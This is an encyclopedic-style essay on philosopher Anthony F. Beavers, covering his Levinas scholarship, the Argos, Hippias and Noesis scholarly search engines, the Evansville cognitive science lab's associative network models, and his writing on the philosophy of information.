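# Anthony F. Beavers: a career in philosophy and computing

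## Education and early work on Levinas, to the mid-1990s

Anthony F. Beavers is an American philosopher who spent his career at the University of Evansville, in Indiana, where much of his work connected philosophy and computing. He built some of the first search engines for academic philosophy, served as president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, and argued that moral machines could make ethics lose its meaning. His career had an unusual starting point in the ethics of Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995), a French philosopher who held that morality begins in the encounter with another person, before any reasoning about it.

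Beavers took his BA (1985) and MA (1987) in philosophy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, and his PhD at Marquette University in 1990, according to the author's note to his book *Levinas beyond the Horizons of Cartesianism* (1995). The note also gives his post at the time, assistant professor of philosophy at Evansville. His first articles had little to do with Levinas. In 1988, while still a graduate student, he published a commentary on a few lines of Aristotle's *Physics* that define nature as a source of being moved and of being at rest. Beavers argued that some recent translations could mislead because they turned "being moved" into an active verb. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists the commentary with its abstract. In 1989 he published an article on desire and love in Descartes's late philosophy, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch.

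### Where the "ought" comes from

Philosophers have never agreed on what turns the fact that someone has fallen in the street into an obligation for a passer-by to help. In an undated lecture, *Introducing Levinas to Undergraduate Philosophers*, Beavers reviews three traditional answers. Kant located the source of obligation in the structure of reason, the utilitarians in the human desire for pleasure, and Aquinas in the will of God. Beavers thinks the choice matters because each source leads to a different account of right and wrong and a different answer to why anyone should be good at all.

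Levinas accepted none of the three. Born in Lithuania, he went to Freiburg in 1928 to study with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the close description of experience as people live it), and attended Martin Heidegger's seminar there. He spent much of the Second World War as a prisoner in a German labor camp for officers, and his family in Lithuania was murdered. His two major books are *Totality and Infinity* (1961) and *Otherwise than Being* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* (2006) describes his project as an attempt to make ethics "first philosophy", the place that earlier thinkers had given to metaphysics or theology. Levinas describes an event in which one person meets another and is already responsible for them, and he offers no rules of conduct. According to the same entry, his philosophy is not an ethics if ethics means self-legislation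 by reason, the calculation of happiness or the cultivation of virtue.

### The Cartesian problem

Beavers's reason for describing this event depends on what he meant by Cartesianism, which covers more than the doctrines of Descartes. In the abstract of another undated paper, *Cartesian Mechanisms and Transcendental Philosophy*, he identifies a line of thought running from Descartes into German philosophy, on which the pure intellect has no immediate access to anything outside the mind. In the lecture, he describes three stages. Descartes holds that every idea is a work of the mind, so he has to explain how ideas can give knowledge of things that exist independently. He appeals to God, who exists and would not deceive. Kant rules out this appeal to God. Husserl therefore concludes, in the fifth of his *Cartesian Meditations*, that other people are present to me only in the sense that I give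 them. Levinas knew this text well, having helped to translate it into French.

Beavers sees this as a problem for ethics as much as for the theory of knowledge. Aquinas, Kant and Mill all assume that ethics concerns other people as they really are. But if ideas are only interpretations, they can't put us in contact with those people, and an ethics founded on ideas concerns only the philosopher's interpretations of them. Ethics therefore requires prior contact with the other person, through something other than thought.

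The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is easier to challenge, and Beavers asks his students to accept it only for the sake of what follows. Heidegger rejected the picture behind it. Kant had called it a scandal that philosophy still lacked a proof of the external world, and Heidegger answered that the scandal was that anyone asked for one, since human beings dwell in the world before they represent it. Beavers sets out this reply in *Cartesian Mechanisms*. A reader who agrees with Heidegger, or who simply thinks that seeing a person puts one in touch with that person, will not see the barrier that Levinas is supposed to get us past. Beavers partly concedes the point in the lecture, saying that people doubt the existence of others only in theory, not on the street or in a classroom. He takes that as a reason to look for the contact in everyday life.

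### From the self to the other

Someone who sorts a stranger into a racial, sexual or other category from then on deals with the category rather than the person. Levinas calls this way of knowing people totalization, and Beavers applies the term to any case in which I have decided what a person is about before that person has spoken. He calls it a violence, and unethical in itself, because it shuts off the contact that ethics presupposes. In *Emmanuel Levinas and the Prophetic Voice of Postmodernity*, Beavers argues more generally that if knowledge stays inside the self, as Levinas says it must, then nobody can know the Other (capitalized to mean another person rather than another thing), and social life must have a different structure from knowledge.

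So Levinas turns from knowledge to what he calls sensibility, life as people feel it before they think about it. People live *from* things, as when they eat bread and it becomes part of their body. Beavers adds that a listener digests the "Moonlight" Sonata in much the same way. Levinas sees the things around us as nourishment, where Heidegger had described them as tools. Enjoyment also includes a memory of the hunger that came before it, and that memory reveals a gap between the eater and the bread. The self first appears in this gap, as the one who was in need. It is happy and thoroughly selfish, since it turns whatever it meets into more of itself.

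The self then meets something it cannot consume, another person, who pushes back. Beavers stresses that at this stage the self feels a weight against it and surprise, but does not *know* the other in any ordinary sense. Levinas calls what it meets the face, by which he means the presence of someone who will not become part of the self, more than a set of features. He words the demand the face makes as the commandment "thou shalt not kill". The self is obligated to live ethically with this person even though it never agreed to.

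Beavers uses two more of Levinas's terms to describe what the meeting does to the self. Proximity is the immediacy of the other person, which has nothing to do with distance or kinship. The other is near to me insofar as I am responsible for him. Substitution is harder, and Beavers admits that Levinas is vague about it. The self is in the other's place as a hostage, and it did not get there by imagination, because this happens before there are ideas. Responsibility here is close to responsiveness. It comes before freedom and reason, a point on which Levinas disagrees with Kant. He also disagrees with Sartre, who saw the arrival of another person as the start of an antagonism. Beavers concludes that the moral "ought" comes from the moment at which another human being appears as a person and not as a thing.

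(The lecture simplifies a little. Beavers follows the order of *Totality and Infinity* but takes the hostage and substitution from *Otherwise than Being*, and he warns in a note that Levinas had changed his mind about the order between the two books.)

Beavers gives students who are tired of this vocabulary an everyday example. Someone walking ahead of you pushes a garbage can into the street. You may pick it up or leave it, but you will not feel that the can has suffered an injustice. If the same man pushes a person into the street, and the person looks up at you from the ground, you feel a pull to help. That pull is what Levinas means by the command. Beavers anticipates an objection from ethicists who hold that anyone who helps because they want to is satisfying their own desire, so the act has no true moral worth. He replies that the desire itself needs explaining, and that on Levinas's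 view it is the effect of a command the person has already received.

This is very good as description but weaker as explanation. A psychologist could attribute the same pull to upbringing or evolved sympathy, in which case it would reveal something about human beings without obliging them to do anything. Many people also feel the pull and ignore it. Beavers can reply that he never offered a proof. If the "ought" arises before reason, rational argument cannot establish it, and Levinas can only make what Beavers calls an "evocative appeal". That reply is consistent, but it implies that a listener who hears no command has made no mistake that anyone could point out. It also understates how much of the lecture is argument. The step from "ideas are interpretations" to "contact must happen elsewhere" is reasoning, and can be assessed like any other argument.

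### What Levinas takes from Descartes

Beavers's 1995 book treats Descartes more favorably than his earlier work, which had presented him as the source of the problem. According to the publisher's description, the 146-page book presents Levinas's ethical thought as "the moral completion of Cartesianism". Beavers begins with Descartes on mind and body, and with the question of how consciousness relates to a world beyond it. He then sketches Levinas's whole ethical metaphysics to show what it draws from Descartes, especially the idea of infinity and a philosophy of sensibility.

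Levinas takes the idea of infinity from the third of Descartes's *Meditations*. Descartes finds in himself the idea of an infinite being, and argues that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. A finite mind could not have produced this idea, so something infinite must exist that did. Levinas keeps the structure of the idea but not the proof of God. It is a thought whose object always exceeds it, and the thinker who has it also knows that it falls short. Levinas finds that excess in the face of another person, but in his first original essay, *On Escape* (1935), infinity had to do with the urge to get out of oneself and other people played little part, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

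Levinas's other, less famous debt to Descartes concerns sensation. Descartes refused to count sensations as clear and distinct ideas. In the sixth *Meditation*, he says the senses serve to show an embodied creature what will help or harm it. Levinas admired this account, which most readers take as a demotion of the senses, because it leaves room for a contact with the world that is not just an inferior kind of knowledge. His whole account of bread and enjoyment depends on such contact.

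"Completion" may not be the right word, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Husserl, Heidegger and Hegel, but not Descartes, as the three philosophers with whom Levinas was in constant argument. One could as easily say that Levinas took two exceptions in Descartes, the one idea that the mind did not make and the sensations that are not really ideas, and used them against the rest of the system. Still, the exceptions are in Descartes's text, and a reading that starts from them explains why Levinas, who was so hostile to the idea of a self-enclosed mind, kept going back to Descartes, who had enclosed it. The usual account of Levinas as Heidegger's critic leaves that unexplained.

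### The dissertation and the problem of reciprocity

In his 1990 dissertation, *The Metaphysics of Affectivity and Ethical Responsibility*, Beavers set out to show that nobody may dismiss emotions in ethical matters as "merely subjective". In the first chapter, he defends this claim against Descartes's *Meditations*, Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* and Husserl. In the second, he draws on Descartes's later works and on Hume to make a more positive claim, that feeling confirms that what an idea represents exists outside the mind, which ideas alone cannot do. In the third, he turns to Levinas, who goes further and holds that affective contact with a person is already ethical.

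That second chapter is more important than its position suggests. In the lecture, Beavers simply states that people discover sensations and do not invent them. A skeptic will ask why a feeling should be better evidence of an outside world than an idea is, since dreamers have both. In the chapter, Beavers appeals to Hume and the later Descartes to try to support his claim.

The dissertation also contains his one open disagreement with Levinas. Beavers argues that Levinas shows that I am responsible to and for other people, but not that they are essentially responsible to and for me. This gap is serious for a normative ethics, a theory of what people should do, because on a strict reading someone exploited by a neighbor has duties toward the neighbor and no grounds for complaint. Levinas intended the imbalance. He told the interviewer Philippe Nemo that reciprocity was the other person's affair,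 and he brought in justice only with the arrival of a third person, whose claims compete with the second's. Whether that is enough depends on whether one wants practical guidance from him. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Catherine Chalier's *What Ought I to Do?*, a comparison of Kant and Levinas, points out that Kant wrote at length on concrete morals while Levinas never dealt with "applied" ethics. Beavers wanted an ethics that could guide conduct, and in his last chapter he suggested revisions to Levinas that would make the responsibility mutual.

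### Kant, Sartre and a turn toward artificial intelligence

Beavers also kept returning to Kant. In "Freedom and Autonomy" (1990) he argued that Kant and Sartre agree as widely about what morality is as they disagree about which acts are right, and he defended Sartre's general theory against the more rigid rules that Kant drew from his own. In an undated paper also listed on PhilPeople, he approached the question of the Levinas lecture through Kant, trying to find the precise moment at which reason acquires an "ought". He remarks there that to speak of a *moment* at all is already to have left Kant's metaphysics of morals behind.

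He also continued to write about Descartes, publishing an article on passion and sexual desire in 2000, but by then he had been building search engines for several years and was starting to bring his work in philosophy and computing together. In *Phenomenology and Artificial Intelligence*, Beavers (2002) addressed the common view that phenomenology is useless to people who build or study minds because first-person descriptions are not causal explanations. He granted that this may be true of phenomenology in a weak sense, as mere description, but he thought that phenomenology in a more formal sense, as a method, might well produce results. Gouveia and Morujão cite the article in their paper on what phenomenology can offer the design of intelligent systems.

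## Search engines for philosophy: Argos, Hippias and Noesis, 1996 to 2011

The search engines came out of the difficulty of finding relevant, reliable pages on the early web. In 1996 a search for "Plato" on AltaVista, one of the big general search engines of the time, returned 44,000 results. Some had nothing to do with the philosopher, since Plato was also the name of a beer, a town in Illinois, a consulting business and several computer programs, and *plato* is Spanish for a plate. *Evaluating Search Engine Models for Scholarly Purposes* (Beavers 1998), a report for D-Lib Magazine, uses this example to illustrate two problems. Finding relevant pages took too long, and because anyone could publish a page, readers who were not already experts had trouble telling whether to rely on it.

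One remedy under discussion was the meta-tag, a hidden label in which an author would describe a page in a standard form that search engines could read. Beavers objected that an engine that depended on tags would cover very little of the web until most authors adopted the same ones, and that tags would not distinguish good pages from bad ones. In 1995 a small team at Evansville began looking for a method that would work on the existing web. The team later became the Internet Applications Laboratory, a low-budget group of undergraduate interns working under one faculty adviser.

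### How Argos worked

Argos, the first of these search engines, went online in October 1996 and covered the ancient and medieval world. Beavers created it with Hiten Sonpal, according to Digital Classicist Wiki's *Argos*. It was a limited area search engine, which indexed only a part of the web that scholars had chosen.

The team left the choice of pages to several scholars who already kept well-known lists of links to good material in ancient and medieval studies, and enlisted the main lists as "associate sites". A crawler, a program that visits web pages and collects their text for an index, went through each associate site and every page it linked to. Normally it stopped there, but the site's editor could add instructions to the HTML telling the crawler to skip a link or to continue for a second or third step. Those extra steps had to stay on the same server and further down the same chain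 of directories, so a link to an online edition of Homer could bring in the separate books of the poem without everything else on that university's server.

The team updated the Argos index every week. A page entered the index when an associate editor linked to it and was dropped when the editor removed the link, so nobody at Evansville had to keep a list. According to *Targeted web spiders*, an account of similar search tools for law, the developers thought general search engines took a couple of months to update a site, and they estimated that 98% of the links in Argos worked at any given time.

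Users could search the index for a word, a phrase or a Boolean combination (words joined by "and", "or" or "not"). They could not limit a search to one type of material, because Argos could not separate essays from images or book reviews. The results looked untidy because Argos took each title from the page itself. Still, a search for "Plato" returned about 300 pages, all about the philosopher.

Argos was a modest operation. In January 1997 a user asked a classicists' mailing list whether "our beloved Argos" had gone for good. Beavers explained, in a reply preserved in Schmitzer's *(Fwd) ARGOS search* (1997), that electricians were turning off the power to rewire parts of the university. Argos had a backup supply, but the internet connection failed during the outages. He added that a second edition of the index would soon more than double the database, which eventually reached about 14,000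 pages.

Beavers wrote in the D-Lib report that the procedure guaranteed that a professional academic had selected every page in Argos. He openly acknowledged its lapses. One of the associates, "the most scholarly and well-established in fact", kept supplying a picture of a dog dressed up for Christmas, and the team took four months to get another associate to block a hidden link to a pornographic site. He does not mention that when the crawler continued to a second or third step, it collected pages that no associate had chosen individually, so the scholars had vouched for those pages only as part of a linked group.

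As a remedy, Beavers suggested a vote in which a page would need links from more than one associate to enter the index, but the laboratory had not built this by the end of 1998. It did try using a single associate for Jurist, a legal site that the law professor Bernard Hibbitts ran. The laboratory sent its crawler over Hibbitts's pages alone, so he had full control of the contents and did not have to deal with colleagues' different standards.

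### Was Argos the first?

The developers of Argos described it on its website as "the first peer-reviewed, limited area search engine" on the web. *Targeted web spiders* quotes the claim but attributes it to them. The rivals for which it gives dates came later. DIAL Search, for law, appeared in August 1997 and Legal Search New Zealand that December. Another possible rival is Neuroscience Web Search, Fred Lenherr's index of more than 112,000 pages. Scout Archives' review, *Neuroscience Web Search*, compared the two and noted that Argos was peer reviewed and clear about its sources, while Lenherr's much larger engine was neither. The review does not establish which was older. If Lenherr's was, Argos was first only among peer-reviewed engines.

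Calling Argos "peer-reviewed" is generous. Peer review usually means that experts read work and decide whether it deserves publication, but the associate editors linked to pages that were already public, and nobody wrote reports on them. When Beavers discussed another project in 1998, he reserved the phrase "true peer-review" for journals. Argos may well have been the first search engine to give a group of scholars control of its index, which was a real innovation, but the claim that it was first rests on its developers' word.

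### Hippias and "question begging"

Hippias (1997), edited by Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, applied the same method to philosophy. The laboratory changed little technically because it wanted to see whether the method would transfer to another subject. Once the team had the associate sites, it built Hippias in a weekend. Hippias started with seven of these sites, including David Chalmers's collection of philosophy resources, according to Scout Archives' *Hippias* (1997).

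A librarian tried Hippias against AltaVista around 2000 for *Internet Resources*, a guide to philosophy sites for the Association of College & Research Libraries. The search was for "question begging", the philosophers' term for an argument that assumes what it is meant to prove. Hippias returned 133 links, and the reviewer was sure that the vast majority dealt closely with circular argument. AltaVista returned more than 5,000, and only five of the first ten had to do with the fallacy. (The developers of Argos had got the same proportion from another general engine, Infoseek. It returned 1,506 results for "Plato", and five of the first ten concerned the Greek one, if one counts a popular piece about Atlantis.)

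These numbers are less one-sided than they look. The reviewer counted the relevant results among AltaVista's first ten but gave no such count for Hippias. Even if only one in twenty of AltaVista's results were relevant, that would be 250 pages, nearly twice as many as Hippias found in total. Hippias left users with less to sort through but missed some relevant pages. I expect a student who wanted a few dependable pages would have chosen Hippias, and someone writing a dissertation on circular reasoning would have used both.

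The reviewer also complained that Hippias offered no browsing, Boolean operators or phrase search. Without phrase search, the user in the example could not search for "question" and "begging" side by side. The small index made up for the crude search, since a collection of philosophy pages contains few unrelated uses of the two words. The reviewer still recommended Hippias as the place to start a search.

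### Noesis and the one-link-at-a-time catalog

Beavers announced a beta version of Noesis on September 2, 1998, in a message that Conrad forwarded to a mailing list about biblical Greek (*Fwd*, 1998). The beta had new search routines and an index that users could browse by author or by collection. The larger change was that Noesis no longer depended on crawling associate sites.

The change came from a thought experiment in which Beavers imagined that every page in a list of Argos results had the same layout and cataloging information. The list would then look like a single encyclopedia that scholars around the world were writing together. He concluded that it already was one, and that only readers' expectations about format kept them from noticing. But an encyclopedia does not need 14,000 entries on the ancient world, and two or three of the best biographies of Plato would serve readers better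 than every one on the web.

So the laboratory began to catalog philosophy pages individually in its own database. It recorded each page's author, the author's institution, the title and the type of resource, such as a professional essay, an undergraduate lecture, a book review or a primary text. Users could then search only book reviews, for example, which Argos had never allowed. Entering a link took less than a minute, and Beavers estimated that two student workers could easily add more than 1,000 a week. At that rate, they would have matched the whole of Argos in about fourteen weeks. A robot dealt with dead links, but people had to keep doing the cataloging, and Beavers expected this to become a problem as the web grew.

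At first the catalog admitted only work by people with PhDs in philosophy. This rule was based on the author rather than the individual page, and Beavers called it temporary. He wanted to accredit pages by their use instead. Philosophers would assemble personal libraries from the Noesis catalog, and a robot would accredit pages based on their selections. By about 2000, philosophers with doctorates and doctoral students who had only their dissertations left to finish could register and endorse pages.

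Beavers used the same database model for a site on Plato's dialogues, which he built for his own teaching. It set translations side by side and linked each passage to the Greek, and a program let readers comment on the text and on one another's comments. In a class of twenty, half the students wrote commentaries and the other half replied. He said in *New Virtual Learning Environment for Philosophy Students*, a university press release on Newswise, that students wrote differently when they were "writing to be read". He did not think such sites could replace the classroom, and said he did not believe in distance education for non-technical fields.

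In his most ambitious plan, the Goliath Project, Beavers and the International Consortium for Alternative Academic Publication would index independent online journals in every discipline. The project's crawler, DAVID, would read standard tags where a journal had them and rely on human catalogers where it did not, so the project would not have to wait for everyone to agree on a standard. Beavers hoped that free journals with a good index would start to count in university decisions on promotion and tenure, and that scholars could distribute their work without commercial publishers. He expected to finish the software by the end of January 1999. Much later he added a note to his 2011 paper on Noesis, warning that the earlier papers contained ideas that would never be developed.

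### Suber's plans for peer review

By 2002 Noesis had reached version 2.0, and Suber was its co-editor. He described it in *Noesis*, published in Campus Technology, and credited Beavers with envisioning the software's features and putting them into practice. Topic editors had taken over much of the selection. Each watched one area of philosophy and added pages through a web form, and if an area grew too large, it could be divided and another editor recruited. This addressed the labor problem Beavers had foreseen. Users could also narrow searches much further than before, to one editor's collection, one author, a few trusted journals or a collection of their own.

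For version 3.0, Suber planned to let users make as many collections as they liked and "adopt" one another's. A scholar building a collection on Greek philosophy could adopt one colleague's pages on Plato and another's on Aristotle, without having to be an expert on the whole field. Whenever either colleague made a change, the larger collection would change too.

Suber also thought that adoptions could partly serve as peer review. An article included in three collections would have three endorsements, but he wanted to weigh endorsements as well as count them. An endorsement would count for more if other scholars had adopted the collection it came from or endorsed the editor's own writings. Users could then turn a "quality knob" to get a few highly rated results or a larger, more mixed set. Google was already ranking web pages on a similar principle, using links instead of adoptions. The scheme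 was clever but needed many participants, because in a small subfield a few friends could have moved their own work far up the list by adopting one another's collections.

Noesis could link only to texts that were free to read. Suber saw this limit as an advantage. He argued that if Noesis became useful enough, journals behind a paywall would have one more reason to remove it.

### Handing the index to Google

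The beta of Noesis 4.0, which Beavers launched in December 2006, ran on Google. A new service called Google Co-op let people build a search engine over sites of their own choosing, while Google did the crawling and answered the queries. The Noesis team could now add an entire website in one step and label it, so that users could search only departments, for example, or only journals. The announcement, which Suber reprinted in Open Access News's *Searching OA philosophy* (2006), described this as indexing "regions" of the web instead of the documents in them. (Suber was by then an editorial consultant to the project. He told his readers so, and advised them not to take his word for its merits.)

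This got rid of most of the cataloging. It also moved editorial control again, this time to anyone who managed pages inside an indexed region. In Argos, the people who kept lists of links had held that control, and in earlier versions of Noesis, catalogers and topic editors had held it. Now a professor who posted a new paper on a faculty website also added it to Noesis, perhaps without knowing that Noesis existed. A personal picture unrelated to philosophy would have been added in the same way.

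Pasin (2007), in *Philosophical Search engine*, tested the new version by searching for "ontology", which in philosophy means the study of what exists. The top result was Tom Gruber, a computer scientist known for defining the word in its other sense, as a formal description of the concepts in a domain. Pasin asked whether Plato and Husserl knew about this. This was only one search, and the dataset was still small, according to the announcement. But the result suggests a problem that choosing sites cannot fix. The Noesis team decided which pages could appear, but Google presumably ranked them, using methods that were not designed for philosophers. The quality ranking that Suber had sketched in 2002 would have addressed this problem.

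In December 2007 the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) awarded Beavers a $75,400 fellowship to develop Noesis as a search engine and index for academic philosophy "across disciplines". NEH (2008) lists his institution as Evansville, although development took place at Indiana University. The NEH also awarded $400,000 over two years to the Indiana Philosophy Ontology project, a separate effort to build interactive tools for learning philosophy (Indiana Daily Student, *Philosophy ontology project will receive $400K*, 2009).

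### Letting the profession speak for itself

In *Noesis and the encyclopedic internet vision* (Synthese, 2011), Beavers presents Noesis as a map of the profession as well as a search tool. The paper's references to websites date from March 2009, so it probably describes the project as it stood then. Beavers asks how to represent philosophy fairly, and claims that Noesis has two advantages over many other representations. It changes constantly, and it is inclusive because it "lets the profession speak for itself" about what philosophy is, how people practice it and why it matters.

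The first advantage is real, because when philosophers change their pages, the index changes after the next crawl, while a printed survey of the field starts to go out of date as soon as it is published.

The second claim is only partly right, because someone at Noesis still had to decide what counted as a philosophy site. Noesis 4.0 covered professional associations, philosophy departments, faculty websites, online journals and reference works, and users could suggest additions. The 2006 announcement made the selection clearer than the later slogan did, stating that "credentialed scholars" determined the content. Philosophers who had no university post, or whose department had a poor website, were less likely to be found. Work behind a paywall was missing altogether, and in 2006 that included much of what philosophers would have called their best work.

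Beavers could reasonably reply that every representation draws a boundary somewhere. An encyclopedia's editors choose the authors and topics and can ask for changes to the text, while the Noesis team chose only where to search. If it had indexed, say, every philosophy department in a country, its own taste would hardly have affected the selection. I think a narrower claim than the paper's is therefore defensible, namely that Noesis let philosophers who had a place in the profession's institutions and something free to read online describe philosophy in their own words, though it did not let them decide whose work ranked first.

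### What became of them

Argos went offline in February 2003, according to the Digital Classicist Wiki. There seems to be no public notice of Noesis's closure or of a major version after the work at Indiana, and it is unclear whether any form of it still runs. Beavers wrote in the Synthese paper that unanticipated changes in technology had shifted the project's direction over the previous decade. By October 2025 he was an adjunct faculty member in cognitive science at Indiana University, where he was leading a study of the defunding and decline of college philosophy programs (Sandweiss, 2025, *IU researcher awarded MacArthur grant to study decline of college philosophy*).

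## Cognitive science at Evansville and the presidency of IACAP

The Internet Applications Laboratory, which had built Argos and Noesis, gradually moved from search engines to models of thinking. It became the Digital Humanities Lab as that field grew, and later the Cognitive Science Modeling Laboratory, according to the University of Evansville's *Cognitive Science Modeling Laboratory*. More than fifty students have worked there.

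Beavers was also the founding director of the university's program in cognitive science, which studies the mind by combining psychology, computing, neuroscience and philosophy. The Center for Philosophy of Science's *Anthony Beavers* gives him that title but no year. He was teaching the subject by about 2005. An alumnus of the class of 2009 recalls in the University of Evansville's *After Graduation* that Beavers's enthusiasm won him over in an introductory course he took as a freshman.

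Items in the University of Evansville's *News* (2017) help date his later posts. He was still directing cognitive science in April 2013. By that September he chaired the Department of Philosophy and Religion, and Derek Jones, an assistant professor of philosophy, was running the program. By February 2016 Beavers directed the modeling laboratory. An undated profile, INSEIT's *Beavers F. Anthony*, also lists him as coordinator of the philosophy program. He was emeritus by 2021, when he held a fellowship in Pittsburgh. Short biographies that list him as director of both cognitive science and the Digital Humanities Laboratory describe his position in about 2012.

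### Networks that grow

Much of the laboratory's work concerned what Beavers called dynamic associative networks. In an ordinary artificial neural network, a programmer decides the number of nodes and how they connect. Training then adjusts the weights, which set the strength of each connection, until the network gives good answers, after which they usually stay fixed. The Evansville networks had no predetermined structure. The laboratory wrote that "we promiscuously add nodes" wherever they improve performance. The weights also changed, by a method taken from information theory. The networks learned from individual cases and could take in new information without retraining.

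An invented example shows how these principles could work together. A user tells a network about a duck (two legs, feathers, quacks), a hen (two legs, feathers, clucks), a dog (four legs, fur, barks) and a cow (four legs, hide, moos). The network adds a node for each animal and each new feature, and links each animal to its features. To ask a question, the user switches on some features and sees which animal receives the strongest signal. If all links counted equally, switching on "four legs" and "quacks" would leave the duck, the dog and the cow tied at one point each.

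Weights based on information break the tie. One simple rule gives a feature a weight of log₂(N/n), where N is the number of animals the network has met and n is the number that have the feature. Two of the four animals have four legs, so that feature is worth log₂(4/2) = 1 bit. Only one quacks, so quacking is worth log₂(4/1) = 2 bits, and the duck wins. If the user now adds a frog, with four legs and a croak, "four legs" falls to log₂(5/3), or about 0.74 bits, and "quacks" rises to about 2.32. Nobody has to retrain anything, because the weights follow from the counts. (This is a textbook rule, and Beavers's own may have been different.)

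The question was faulty, since no four-legged animal quacks. The network still found the animal the user probably had in mind, but gave no sign that anything was wrong. A practical version would have to check whether the best match fits the question.

A well-known earlier model, which James McClelland published in 1981, stores facts about the members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Middlesex University's *Jets and Sharks* lists Art as a Jet in his forties who is single, left school after junior high and works as a pusher. According to Virtual Labs' *Parallel and distributed processing*, the user finds out about another member, Ralph, by setting the "Ralph" node to its maximum, letting the other nodes adjust in turn until nothing changes, and reading off the result. Switching on "Jets" instead activates the features that Jets tend to share, even though no one entered a description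 of a typical Jet.

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, although both are birds. Psychologists call this a typicality effect. Beavers discussed it in "Typicality Effects and Resilience in Evolving Dynamic Associative Networks", a paper listed in *Complex Adaptive Systems* (2010), from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Networks of this kind are attractive as models of the mind partly because they can produce typicality effects without storing definitions.

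The laboratory's other models were small. One recognized simple shapes anywhere in an artificial visual field, and another could remember any seven-digit number in order. A rudimentary language program treated speech as stimulus and response, the behaviorist view that the linguist Noam Chomsky had attacked. In the most ambitious model on the university's list, a network controlled an eight-bit register and carried out the standard machine-level operations of a computer. This partly answers critics who say that association cannot account for exact, step-by-step reasoning. But Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that people can wire simple units together to compute logical functions, so the answer is much stronger if the network learned the operations than if students built them in.

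The same doubt applies to the nodes, because if the builders had to decide when to add one, the method had the same labor problem as the early Noesis catalog. The ability to add facts without retraining was an advantage, since ordinary networks can lose old knowledge when they train on new material. Still, the systems that came to dominate artificial intelligence are conventional networks that learn their own features from huge amounts of data, and there is no evidence in the Evansville list that dynamic associative networks could have grown to that scale.

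Students also worked on agent-based models, which simulate many individuals following simple rules to see how the group behaves. They used these models to study traffic lights in Evansville and, in a project called Remodeling Kallipolis, to simulate parts of the ideal city in Plato's *Republic*. A two-year project to predict the winners of National Football League games reached 70% accuracy, which the university calls "well over a coin toss". Bookmakers' favorites, a harder standard to beat, win roughly two games in three. The margin of error on a 70% record over a single 256-game season is about six percentage points either way, so the students may have done slightly better than someone who always picked the favorite, or they may have been lucky.

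### What a message tells you

The weights rest on the idea that a rare signal carries more information than a common one. That idea also belongs to the philosophy of information, a field Beavers helped introduce to students. In *A Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of Information*, Beavers (2016) asks what information is and why the answer might matter to the rest of philosophy. The paper had been online for about six years and had more than 3,000 views on Academia.edu alone when the Brazilian journal *Logeion* asked to publish it.

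Beavers begins with Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Three binary digits can represent eight states, because log₂(8) = 3. Shannon's other measure, entropy, is the average uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin weighted to land heads nine times in ten still supplies about 0.47 bits per toss. Beavers says that we can learn nothing new from a weighted coin because it is predictable, but this is strictly true only of a coin that always lands the same way.

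Shannon's theory does not deal with meaning. A page of poetry and a page of random letters can take up the same number of bits. Philosophers have mostly wanted an account of semantic information, which is information *about* something. One popular approach keeps Shannon's link with probability, so that the less probable a statement is, the more information it carries. Beavers's example is "a four-legged animal that quacks". Readers think of a duck, despite the legs, because hardly any other animal quacks.

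The principle has implausible consequences in extreme cases. A correct mathematical conclusion has a probability of 100% given its premises, so it should be uninformative, yet people learn things from mathematics. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction. Contradictions are the least probable statements, so they should be the most informative, as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap noticed in 1952. Fred Dretske pointed out that "There is a gnu in my backyard" is less likely than the same sentence about a dog but does not mean more.

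Luciano Floridi, the Italian philosopher most closely associated with the field, proposed a remedy for the first two of these. He defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and *true*. A contradiction carries no information because it cannot be true, and a mathematical truth carries none because it rules out no possibility. Beavers thinks this seems to deal with both problems, though he says "the verdict is still out" on whether it works.

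Floridi's definition works much better for contradictions than for theorems. The scandal of deduction was that theorems come out as uninformative when they obviously teach us something, and under Floridi's definition they are still uninformative. A solution has to explain what the mathematician learns. Hintikka tried to do so by distinguishing surface information from depth information, a distinction that Beavers mentions only in his reading list.

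### Floridi and the case for a new philosophy

In *The Philosophy of Information* (2011), Floridi argues that information is more basic than knowledge or existence, the traditional starting points of philosophy. His method comes from computer science, where a programmer chooses a level of abstraction, meaning which features of a system to describe and which to ignore. He concludes that reality is, as far as we can tell, made of informational rather than material structures. He does not think the universe is a digital computer, and he rejects the physicist John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", the idea that every physical thing comes from answers to yes-or-no questions.

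Beavers reads this as a project in the style of Kant, whom he describes as the first philosopher to present the mind as an information processor. The senses supply the input, the mind applies its rules like software, and the output is the world that science can know. The comparison fits Floridi's method better than his conclusion, since Floridi thinks we can know the structure of reality as it is in itself, which Kant denied. It also marks a shift from Beavers's work on Levinas, where he treated a mind that constructs its own world as an obstacle to ethics.

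Floridi's ethics would have surprised Levinas even more. It resembles an ethics that begins with the other person because it centers on the "patient", whoever or whatever is acted on. But Floridi's patients include information objects of every kind, so even the garbage can in Beavers's old lecture would have at least a small claim to respect.

*Floridi historizado* (Beavers, 2013), the Spanish version of a 2011 essay, is Beavers's fullest case for Floridi. It compares the present with the seventeenth century, when Descartes and others used new mathematical methods to free philosophy from the late medieval schools. Floridi had warned that every successful philosophy eventually hardens into a "scholasticism" that mainly repeats itself. Beavers thought that much of academic philosophy had reached this stage, that computing could do for it what mathematics had done for Descartes, and that Floridi's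 book had come at the right time. He says he would now be comfortable leaving medieval philosophy out of the curriculum, although he had created a search engine for the ancient and medieval world.

The comparison with Descartes helps explain why philosophy changes, but it is weak support for Floridi in particular. Historians can see that the mathematical turn succeeded because they know what came after it. Many other people in the seventeenth century proposed new methods that led nowhere, and presumably they also thought their methods were timely. Beavers can show that philosophy needs to respond to computing without showing that Floridi's response is correct.

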